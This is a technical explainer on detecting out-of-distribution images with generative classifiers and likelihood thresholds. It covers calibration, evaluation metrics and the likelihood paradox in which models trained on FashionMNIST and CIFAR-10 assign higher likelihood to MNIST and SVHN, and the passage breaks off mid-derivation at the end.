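# Out-of-distribution detection with class-conditional likelihoods: generative classifiers on FashionMNIST–MNIST and CIFAR-10–SVHN

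## Generative classifiers, likelihoods and the four image datasets

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution. One family of detectors uses a generative classifier, which learns a separate probability density for each class and so measures how well an input fits each one. Much of the research on these detectors uses two pairs of small-image datasets. In FashionMNIST–MNIST, the model is trained on images of clothing, and the OOD inputs are handwritten digits. In CIFAR-10–SVHN, it is trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the OOD inputs are house numbers.

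### Why class probabilities are a weak warning

Most image classifiers are discriminative: they model only p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the input x. A neural network of this kind computes one raw score fₖ(x) per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y = k | x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

The division makes the probabilities sum to one for every x. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier still spreads a total probability of one over its dishes, because it has no output for "none of these".

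An even spread of probability over the classes could be used to flag an unfamiliar input, but networks often fail to produce one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST digits and fed it random Gaussian noise. The top class probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences in scores into large differences in probabilities.

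In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran a harder test by giving an MNIST network 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 alphabets, after removing those that looked like digits. Of the 5,644 images that received a confidence of 1 (to the limit of the computer's precision), 343 were Omniglot characters, so no confidence threshold could have removed them. Their explanation is that training places a boundary between the classes and confidence grows with distance from it, so an input far from all the training data can still be far from the boundary and receive high confidence. They illustrate this in two dimensions and acknowledge that it may not carry over directly to images.

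Class probabilities are nevertheless somewhat useful for OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, even when both are high. The top probability became the standard baseline for OOD detectors, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as not trivial to beat.

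### What OOD detection covers

Yang and colleagues divide distribution shift into semantic shift, in which new classes appear, and covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle seen by a system that has never learned the category, and its example of covariate shift is night-time for a system that knows every object in the scene. Surveys such as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) still divide the field this way, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for finer distinctions within each type because different shifts call for different remedies.

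For classification, Yang and colleagues define OOD detection by semantic shift. OOD inputs belong to none of the training classes, and the detector should flag them without reducing the classifier's accuracy on those classes. Domain generalization, by contrast, aims to keep a classifier accurate under covariate shift, for example by correctly labeling a car photographed at night. A detector that rejects that photograph works against this aim. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject any input that departs from its training distribution.

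OOD detection also differs from detecting errors on in-distribution inputs, a distinction that Hendrycks and Gimpel drew. A badly written 4 that a digit classifier labels as a 9 is an error on an in-distribution input. A Greek letter is out-of-distribution for the same classifier because none of the ten digit labels is correct for it.

A density fitted to images cannot by itself distinguish new classes from new lighting, since both change the distribution of x and either may lower the density. It also cannot reliably identify images that are hard to classify, because these may otherwise be ordinary.

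### Modelling each class

Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), define a generative classifier as one that models the joint distribution of inputs and labels and predicts through Bayes' rule. In practice this means learning p(x|y), the density of inputs within each class, together with the class priors p(y), the share of each class in the data. Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities:

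p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) p(k)

The classifier picks the class y with the largest posterior probability, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). The denominator p(x) is the density of the input x over all classes together, and its logarithm is the marginal likelihood. The logarithm of p(x|y) is the class-conditional likelihood.

The class probabilities from Bayes' rule sum to one, just as softmax outputs do, and the division that produces them removes information about how well an image fits the classes overall. Suppose an image has log-likelihoods of −7,000 and −7,010 under two equally common classes. The first class receives a probability of about 0.99995. An image with log-likelihoods of −12,000 and −12,010 fits both classes far worse but receives exactly the same class probabilities, because any factor common to both classes cancels. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) make the same point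 about uncertain predictions in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. Class probabilities can be 50–50 both for an image that agrees with both classes and for one that agrees with neither, but likelihoods can separate the two cases.

One rule is to refuse any input whose density falls below a threshold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to Bishop (1994). The rule assumes that the learned density is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In the 2018 experiments, this assumption failed on both dataset pairs.

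Generative classifiers can also be less accurate than discriminative ones. Vladimir Vapnik argued that one should solve the classification problem directly and avoid the harder problem of modelling the inputs. Ng and Jordan tested that advice by comparing naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error lower than or equal to that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can approach its own unlimited-data error with a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of input features, while logistic regression needs a number that grows linearly, so naive Bayes can be more accurate on small training sets.

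Deep networks narrow the accuracy gap between generative and discriminative classifiers but don't close it. In experiments by Mackowiak and colleagues, a standard discriminative network reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs. Their generative classifiers ranged from 67.3% to 76.3%, depending on how much weight the training gave to telling classes apart, and the density estimates got worse as accuracy rose.

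### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

Integrating a probability density over a region gives the probability of that region, while any single point of a continuous variable has probability zero. The density at a point can exceed one (a uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has density 10), and it depends on the units. Dividing every pixel value by 256 multiplies the density of an image with D values by 256 to the power D, although the image is the same. A log-likelihood is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others on the same scale.

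Digital images add a complication, because their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A continuous model could place an ever narrower, ever taller spike on each whole number and reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test images, without learning anything about pictures. The usual cure is dequantization: one adds random noise u, uniform between 0 and 1, to every value. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show why this restores a sensible meaning. Let q be the model's density, and let Q(x) be the integral of q over the unit cube of noisy versions of image x. Q(x) is a true probability for the original image. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

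average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x)

The log-likelihood on noisy images is thus a lower bound on the log-probability of the original images. Raising it is also useful for compression, since an ideal lossless scheme built on the model would need −log₂ Q(x) bits to encode an image x.

Dividing such a bit count by the number of input values gives bits per dimension (BPD). Lower BPD means higher likelihood. To convert to a log-likelihood in natural units (nats):

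log p(x) = −BPD × D × ln 2

A model that treats all 256 values of every pixel as equally likely scores exactly 8 BPD. For comparison, Nalisnick and colleagues report 3.464 BPD for CIFAR-10 test images under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values, so this corresponds to an average log-likelihood of about −7,376 nats per image.

Dividing by D makes large differences in likelihood look small. One BPD is worth 543 nats for a 28 × 28 grey image and 2,129 nats for a 32 × 32 colour image. A gap of only 0.01 BPD on CIFAR-10 is therefore 21 nats, or a factor of nearly two billion in density.

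Quantities that matter for classification can be tiny on this scale. With ten equally common classes, the marginal log-likelihood is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, below the log-likelihood under the best-fitting class, which is about 0.001 BPD for a CIFAR-10 image. Theis and colleagues use similar arithmetic to show that likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of the images a model generates. If a mixture is 1% an excellent model and 99% white noise, 99% of its samples are noise, but its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of the excellent model. The log-likelihoods of two CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of nats.

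### Four ways to obtain a density

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an image to a point z = f(x) under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact density:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues tested Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018. Mackowiak and colleagues turn a flow into a generative classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian in the space of z, with mean μ_y and unit variance. The volume term is then the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, but it stays in the likelihood that an OOD detector would use. With equal priors, the classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest to z.

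Autoregressive models factor the probability of an image as p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) and predict each pixel from the ones before it. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced PixelCNN, which predicts each colour value with a softmax over the 256 possible values, so it yields a true probability and needs no dequantization.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over short codes, with a decoder that maps codes back to images. Computing the exact likelihood would require integrating over all codes, so training maximises a lower bound on it.

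Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image. They too can give a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) uses as a training target. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) points out that these models train on images with Gaussian noise, whereas the usual evaluation adds uniform noise, and that this mismatch worsens the measured likelihood. Small BPD differences between model families can therefore come from how the likelihood is measured. Comparing two datasets under the same model avoids this problem.

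### The two dataset pairs

| Dataset | Content (ten classes each) | Image format | D | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 73,257 / 26,032 |

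MNIST, which dates from 1998, is the oldest of the four datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes its digits as normalised in size and centred in the frame. By 2017 the best classifiers exceeded 99.7% accuracy on it, and *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) offered a harder replacement that researchers could use by changing one download address. Its creators took product photographs from the online shop Zalando, trimmed the margins, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, inverted the brightness and converted the images to grey. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the light background. The ten classes are T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots.

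CIFAR-10 holds small photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky stresses in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that no image belongs to two classes. To build SVHN (Street View House Numbers), described in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) ran an automatic detector over Google Street View images, paid online workers to check and transcribe the digits, and resized each digit to 32 × 32 pixels. Fonts, colours and lighting vary widely, and the team estimated human accuracy at 98%. Another 531,131 easier digits are available for training.

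Nobody designed these datasets for OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel had started the practice of using an existing dataset as the source of unfamiliar inputs, and the two pairs suit it for practical reasons. The classes within each pair do not overlap, which Yang and colleagues treat as a requirement for a valid benchmark. The images within each pair also share a format, which matters even more for likelihoods. A flow accepts only inputs of the size it was built for, and resizing would alter the statistics of the test images. Total log-likelihood also grows roughly in proportion to D, so a comparison between images of different sizes would mostly reflect their size. Because the formats match, Nalisnick and colleagues could train one model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, evaluate them on the MNIST and SVHN test images respectively, and compare the likelihoods directly.

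## Setting up a rule that rejects inputs by class-conditional density

A generative classifier becomes an OOD detector once it has a rule for refusing inputs. Building such a detector takes four steps:

1. Fit a density p(x|y) to the training inputs of each class.
2. Choose a score for how well an input fits, such as its largest class-conditional likelihood.
3. Compute the score on in-distribution data and place a threshold near the low end of the results.
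4. Reject every new input that scores below the threshold, and classify the others.

None of these steps uses OOD data, so they can be followed in the common case where nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### The rule and its thresholds

Wang and Yiu (2020), in *Classification with Rejection*, let a generative classifier make a prediction only when the largest class-conditional likelihood passes a threshold chosen beforehand. Let y* be the class with the largest log p(x|y). The rule is then:

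predict y* if log p(x|y*) ≥ δ(y*); otherwise reject x

Each class y has its own threshold δ(y). Wang and Yiu set it at the 1st or 2nd percentile of log p(x|y) over the training samples of that class that the classifier labels correctly. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 1st percentile leaves roughly 50 of them below the threshold. Wang and Yiu fit their densities to the outputs of a trained encoder network, but the same rule works for densities over pixels.

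Each class needs its own threshold because some classes vary more than others, and a class that spreads over a wider region has a lower density throughout it. For example, if two one-dimensional classes have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a threshold that rejects 1% of the narrow class would reject 15% of the wide one.

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that a threshold on p(x|y) depends only on the order in which the model ranks inputs. The fitted densities therefore do not have to be accurate in absolute terms. If a model overstates every log-likelihood by 500 nats, the thresholds also rise by 500 nats and the decisions stay the same.

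### What the threshold controls

A threshold at the 1st percentile can falsely reject familiar inputs at several times the intended rate of about 1%. Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, built generative classifiers on two CIFAR-10 networks and set thresholds in the same way. The 1st-percentile thresholds rejected 4.10% and 4.19% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and the 2nd-percentile thresholds rejected 6.28% and 5.85%.

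Part of the excess comes from misclassified test images, which often fit their predicted class poorly. The thresholds don't account for these images because they are set using only correctly classified samples. But Wang's accuracy figures imply that the rule also rejects too many correctly classified images. With the smaller network, about 330 of the 410 images rejected at the 1st percentile were classified correctly, which is 3.5% of all correctly classified test images. With the larger network, the figure was 1.7%. A likely reason is that a model fits its training images better than new ones, so a percentile of training scores is too strict for test images.

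Hechtlinger and colleagues avoid this problem by using held-out data. They fit p(x|y) on one part of the training data and set each class's threshold at the α quantile of its scores on the other part. A new in-distribution input then passes the threshold for its true class with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any data distribution, any sample size and any density estimate, however poor, as long as the held-out and new inputs come from the same distribution.

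Their rule also uses the thresholds differently from Wang and Yiu's. It returns every class whose threshold the input passes, and rejects the input if it passes none. Suppose class A has a threshold of −3 and class B a threshold of −8, and an input has log-likelihoods of −4 under A and −6 under B. Wang and Yiu's rule rejects the input because it checks only A, the best-fitting class, whereas Hechtlinger and colleagues' rule returns B.

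Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same kind of calibration as a statistical test. With n held-out inputs, a new input x gets the p-value

p-value = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

Rejecting every input with a p-value of at most 0.01 turns away no more than 1% of familiar inputs on average over all the held-out sets that could have been drawn. A user has only one such set, and the rate for that set can exceed 1%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, show this variation with the extra training images of SVHN. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, aimed for a false rejection rate of 10% with each, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The rates varied around 10%, closely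 following the Beta distribution that the theory predicts.

The same theory shows how much data a threshold needs. If 500 held-out images set a 1% threshold for one class, the actual false rejection rate will lie between about 0.3% and 2.0% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. With fewer than 99 images, the p-value cannot reach 0.01, so the test cannot reject anything at that level. Ten-class datasets have enough images per class to avoid this, but datasets with hundreds of classes may not. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) therefore proposes grouping classes into clusters that share calibration data.

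These guarantees cover only familiar inputs. How many OOD inputs the detector catches depends on where those inputs fall relative to the fitted densities. A random score calibrated in the same way would also reject 1% of familiar inputs, but it would catch only 1% of OOD inputs. A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. When Hechtlinger and colleagues applied their method to ImageNet and accepted a 50% chance of missing the right class, it assigned no class to about a quarter of the ordinary validation images.

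### Three possible scores

A generative classifier provides three scores: the largest class-conditional likelihood, the marginal likelihood log p(x), and the largest posterior probability p(y|x). *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (2019) uses the marginal likelihood for its reject rule.

With K equally likely classes, the largest class-conditional likelihood and the marginal likelihood are almost the same score. The marginal density is the average of the class densities:

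p(x) = (1/K) Σₖ p(x|k)

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large. Dividing by K and taking logarithms gives

log p(x|y*) − ln K ≤ log p(x) ≤ log p(x|y*)

The two scores therefore differ by at most ln K, which is the 2.3 nats given earlier for ten classes. The difference is ln K when a single class accounts for nearly all of the density, and zero when all classes fit the input equally well. If every input had one dominant class, the difference would be constant and the two scores would rank inputs identically. The rankings can differ only when some inputs fit several classes and others fit one. This rarely matters in pixel space but can matter in a feature space with few dimensions.

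Unequal class sizes widen the gap between the marginal likelihood and the class-conditional score. The marginal likelihood weights each class by its prior, so an input that clearly belongs to a class with a prior of 0.1% loses ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, because the class is rare. Hechtlinger and colleagues argue that how common a class is should not affect whether an input fits it, which supports using the class-conditional score.

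Thresholding the posterior is the oldest form of rejection in classification, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C. K. Chow's work of 1957. Chow's rule refuses an input when its largest posterior is too low, and this is the best way to trade errors against refusals when all inputs come from the training distribution. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this ambiguity rejection. They use the term novelty rejection for refusing an input because it is too unlike the training data, which is what a threshold on the density does.

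### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that two classes are equally likely, and that the inputs of one follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, written N(−2, 1), while those of the other follow N(2, 1). The log-density under a class with mean μ is

log p(x|y) = −½ ln(2π) − (x − μ)²/2 ≈ −0.919 − (x − μ)²/2

For each class, 1% of inputs lie more than 2.576 from the mean in either direction. The log-density at that distance is −0.919 − 3.317, or about −4.24, which is the threshold for both classes.

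| x | Largest posterior | Largest log p(x\|y) | log p(x) | Decision at −4.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.92 | −2.92 | accept |
| 2 | 0.9997 | −0.92 | −1.61 | accept |
| 4 | almost 1 | −2.92 | −3.61 | accept |
| 10 | almost 1 | −32.92 | −33.61 | reject |

At x = 10, the posterior of the right-hand class differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, because the input is much closer to 2 than to −2. But the input is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean, and its log-density of −32.9 is far below the threshold. The density rule therefore rejects it, while no practical threshold on the posterior would.

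The results reverse at x = 0. The posterior there is 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, so Chow's rule would reject the input under any useful threshold. The density rule accepts it because inputs two standard deviations from a class mean are fairly common. Hechtlinger and colleagues' rule returns both labels for any x between −0.58 and 0.58. More data would not resolve the ambiguity, because the classes overlap. A system that must guard against both misclassification and unfamiliar inputs needs thresholds on both the posterior and the density.

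The points x = 0 and x = 4 show how the marginal and class-conditional scores differ. Both points lie two standard deviations from the nearest mean, so their largest class-conditional likelihoods are equal. But the marginal log-likelihood is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher at x = 0 because both classes contribute to the density there.

The nominal rate of 1% is also only approximate in this example. An input from the right-hand class that falls below −0.58 is beyond that class's threshold, but the detector accepts it under the wrong label because it is close enough to the left-hand class. The detector rejects only inputs in the outer tails, so the actual false rejection rate is 0.5%. Wang and Yiu's procedure, which leaves misclassified samples out of the calibration, would give a stricter threshold of about −3.6 here and a rate very close to 1%.

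### Measuring how well a detector works

Researchers usually report one of three numbers. To see how they relate, suppose the OOD inputs in the one-dimensional example are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, and the score is the largest class-conditional likelihood.

The rejection rate is the share of a dataset that falls below the detector's threshold. At a threshold of −4.24, the detector rejects 54% of the OOD inputs and 0.5% of the in-distribution ones. The OOD rate means little without the in-distribution rate, because a detector could reject all OOD inputs by rejecting everything. Wang reports that over 98% of SVHN images fall below the thresholds of the CIFAR-10 models, as do 4% to 6% of CIFAR-10 test images.

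AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. With in-distribution inputs as the positives, the true positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score higher. In the example, the AUROC is about 0.84.

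The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It corresponds to a single point on the curve. Lower is better, and the example gives 37%.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treat in-distribution inputs as the positives. Novello and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, and their score is higher for less familiar inputs. Reversing both the labels and the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 becomes the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, this is 80% instead of 37% for the same detector and data. FPR@95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only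 if the papers use the same convention.

None of these figures measures the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it accepts. Wang and colleagues instead plot risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) against coverage (the share of inputs accepted).

### When ranking by density is the best possible

The usual justification for rejecting low-density inputs comes from Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which tested a measure of novelty on data from the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, restate the argument. Suppose that a share π of all inputs is OOD and that these inputs are uniform over some region, with constant density c. By Bayes' rule, an input in that region is more likely to be OOD than familiar when πc > (1 − π) p(x),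 which means

p(x) < πc / (1 − π)

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the best decision is to compare the density with a fixed threshold, whose value depends on π. In the one-dimensional example, where c is 0.05, the threshold on log p(x) is −7.6 if 1% of inputs are OOD and −3.0 if half of them are. Setting the threshold by percentile avoids the need to know π, which cannot be estimated from in-distribution data alone.

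Järve and colleagues extend the argument from a single decision to the whole ranking. Their proof starts from the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density:

r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p(x)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that flagging the inputs with the highest r(x) catches the most OOD inputs at every rate of false rejections. If OOD inputs are uniform, r(x) equals c / p(x), so ranking inputs from lowest to highest density ranks them from highest to lowest r(x). The resulting ROC curve is at least as high as any other detector's at every point, so its AUROC is the largest possible. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, had already used the lemma to show that a density threshold is optimal for uniform novelties, and the AUROC result follows easily from theirs.

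The density in the proof is the marginal p(x). Ranking inputs by their largest class-conditional likelihood may give a different order, but the log of that likelihood differs from ln p(x) by at most ln K when the K classes are equally likely. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on datasets plainly different from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.917 whether or not the likelihood was conditional on the class. With 200 ImageNet classes, conditioning lowered the AUROC from 0.638 to 0.607. They suggest the model may have been too small to learn so many classes.

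Uniformity is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. Ranking by density stays optimal as long as r(x) falls whenever p(x) rises. If familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(0, 9), the OOD inputs are not uniform, but they become more common relative to familiar inputs as distance from zero increases, so ranking by density is still optimal. If the OOD inputs follow N(0, 1/9) instead, they cluster where the familiar density is highest, and ranking by density gives the worst possible order.

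Scott and Blanchard warn that density thresholds can perform "arbitrarily poorly" when novelties are far from uniform and overlap with familiar data. In the two-class example, suppose the OOD inputs form a tight cluster around x = 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nearly all of them receive almost the highest density the model can give, so the AUROC of the largest class-conditional likelihood drops to 0.06. Someone who knew where the OOD inputs were could still reach an AUROC of 0.97 by flagging the inputs closest to 2.

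Scott and Blanchard's remedy is to use information about the novelties themselves. They assume access to a sample of unlabelled inputs that contains some OOD ones, and train a classifier to distinguish this sample from the familiar data. If p_mix is the density of the unlabelled sample and π its share of OOD inputs, then

p_mix(x) / p(x) = (1 − π) + π r(x)

This quantity rises with r(x), so it ranks inputs in the optimal order wherever the OOD inputs lie. The method does not work if the sample contains no OOD inputs, and the ranking is harder to learn if they make up only a small share of the sample. Most detectors built on generative classifiers have no such sample and rely on density alone.

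For images, the uniformity assumption is false in pixel space. Drawing every pixel value uniformly at random produces static, with a negligible chance of producing anything like a handwritten digit or a house number. MNIST and SVHN each occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the proof does not guarantee that a density fitted to FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10 will rank them correctly. Because density depends on the coordinates used to measure it, Järve and colleagues hypothesize that some transformation may always exist that makes the OOD data uniform. However, choosing such a transformation would require knowledge of the OOD data.

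## Testing pixel-level models on the two dataset pairs

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested density-based detection by training one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then scoring test images from both datasets in each pair. Both models gave higher likelihoods to images from the dataset they had not been trained on, whereas a rule that rejects low-likelihood images needs those likelihoods to be lower. Researchers now call this result the likelihood paradox.

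### The size of the reversal

The models were smaller than the original Glow so that each could fit on a single GPU. They still modelled their own data well, with the CIFAR-10 model reaching 3.46 BPD on test images, compared with 3.35 for the full-size version. Training used no class labels, so the scores are marginal likelihoods. The table also includes Glow models trained on MNIST and SVHN.

| Trained on | Scored on | BPD | Average log-likelihood (nats) |
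|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 | −1,577 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 | −1,607 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 | −996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 | −7,210 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 | −7,376 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 | −5,087 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 | −686 |
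| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 | −4,380 |

On FashionMNIST–MNIST, the digits have a higher likelihood on average, by 1.125 BPD or 611 nats per image. On CIFAR-10–SVHN, the house numbers have a higher likelihood, by 1.075 BPD or 2,289 nats per image. An ideal compression scheme built on the CIFAR-10 model would need about 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image but only 7,340 for a house number.

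These gaps are much larger than the ordinary drop in log-likelihood from training to test images. That drop is 30 nats for the FashionMNIST model and 166 nats for the CIFAR-10 model, so the unfamiliar data's advantage is about 20 times as large in the first case and 14 times as large in the second.

Because a few extreme images could distort an average, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted histograms of the individual log-likelihoods, which showed that the whole MNIST and SVHN distributions were shifted towards higher values.

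### What the rejection rule would do

Suppose a detector uses the CIFAR-10 model and rejects any image that scores below the 1st percentile of the CIFAR-10 test scores. It would reject 1% of the CIFAR-10 test images but accept nearly all of the SVHN images, because the average SVHN image scores 2,289 nats above the CIFAR-10 test mean.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the same reversal independently, and their results put a limit on how many house numbers such a rule could catch. Their Glow model had an AUROC of 0.075 on CIFAR-10–SVHN, so a random CIFAR-10 image outscored a random SVHN image only 7.5% of the time. Any SVHN image below the threshold is outscored by the 99% of CIFAR-10 images above it. If r is the share of SVHN images that the rule rejects, then

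0.99 × r ≤ 0.075

and r is at most 7.6%. A detector that rejected images at random would need to turn away the same share of photographs to match that upper limit, but it would at least not favour the house numbers.

Using the same model's largest class-conditional likelihood instead would not help, because the change of at most 2.3 nats is negligible compared with a gap of 611 or 2,289 nats.

Reversing the rule to reject the highest likelihoods would not be safe either. The Glow model of Choi and colleagues correctly gave random noise lower likelihoods than in-distribution images, with an AUROC of 1.00, and did nearly as well on shrunken ImageNet photographs, at 0.938. A reversed rule would accept most of the noise and photographs.

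### Control experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the test with a PixelCNN and a VAE to check whether the reversal was specific to Glow. Both models, neither of which has a volume term, also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods on both dataset pairs. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA. Another trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10, than to ImageNet.

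Choi and colleagues obtained a weaker reversal on FashionMNIST–MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.423 for a VAE. The VAE reconstructed clothing well, but its reconstructions of digits were barely recognisable. This visible failure hardly affected the likelihood estimate, which consisted mostly of pixel-by-pixel reconstruction errors that were numerically similar for the two datasets.

Glow's volume term varies between images because of the model's coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. Larger scales increase the volume term.

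Nalisnick and colleagues separated this term from log p(z), the other part of a flow's log-likelihood. SVHN had slightly lower log p(z) than CIFAR-10, as a detector would need, but its volume term was higher by enough to outweigh this difference. They then trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them. This model's volume term is the same for every image and so cannot affect the ranking, but SVHN still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images.

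The volume term therefore isn't necessary for the paradox, even though it dominates the scores of an ordinary Glow. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow and by each part of the likelihood alone. The rank correlation with the full likelihood was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for log p(z).

Overtraining does not explain the result either. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the BPD of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and the two curves never crossed, so stopping earlier would not have produced the expected order.

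They also trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their densities. The histograms barely changed. This kind of averaging offers little protection because, as with an average over classes, the result is at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, below the highest of the five log-likelihoods. An image gets a low score only if all five models give it one. (Choi and colleagues also used five models, but they penalised disagreement between them, which produced a much better detector.)

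Constant images received the highest likelihoods. A mid-grey image, with every value at 128, scored 0.589 BPD under the CIFAR-10 model, a log-likelihood 6,122 nats above that of the average CIFAR-10 test image. A black image scored 0.339 BPD under the FashionMNIST model. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) lists AUROCs of 0.0 for constant images under both Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

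Random images had the opposite result, at 15.773 BPD under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST model. Both values are worse than the 8 BPD of a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely. So the likelihood rule can reliably reject random images and still accept a blank one.

### Why the reversal runs in one direction

The paradox disappears when the two datasets in a pair swap roles. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a Glow model trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST.

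Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, account for the difference with an identity from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the training distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p_θ the density that the model has learned. Then

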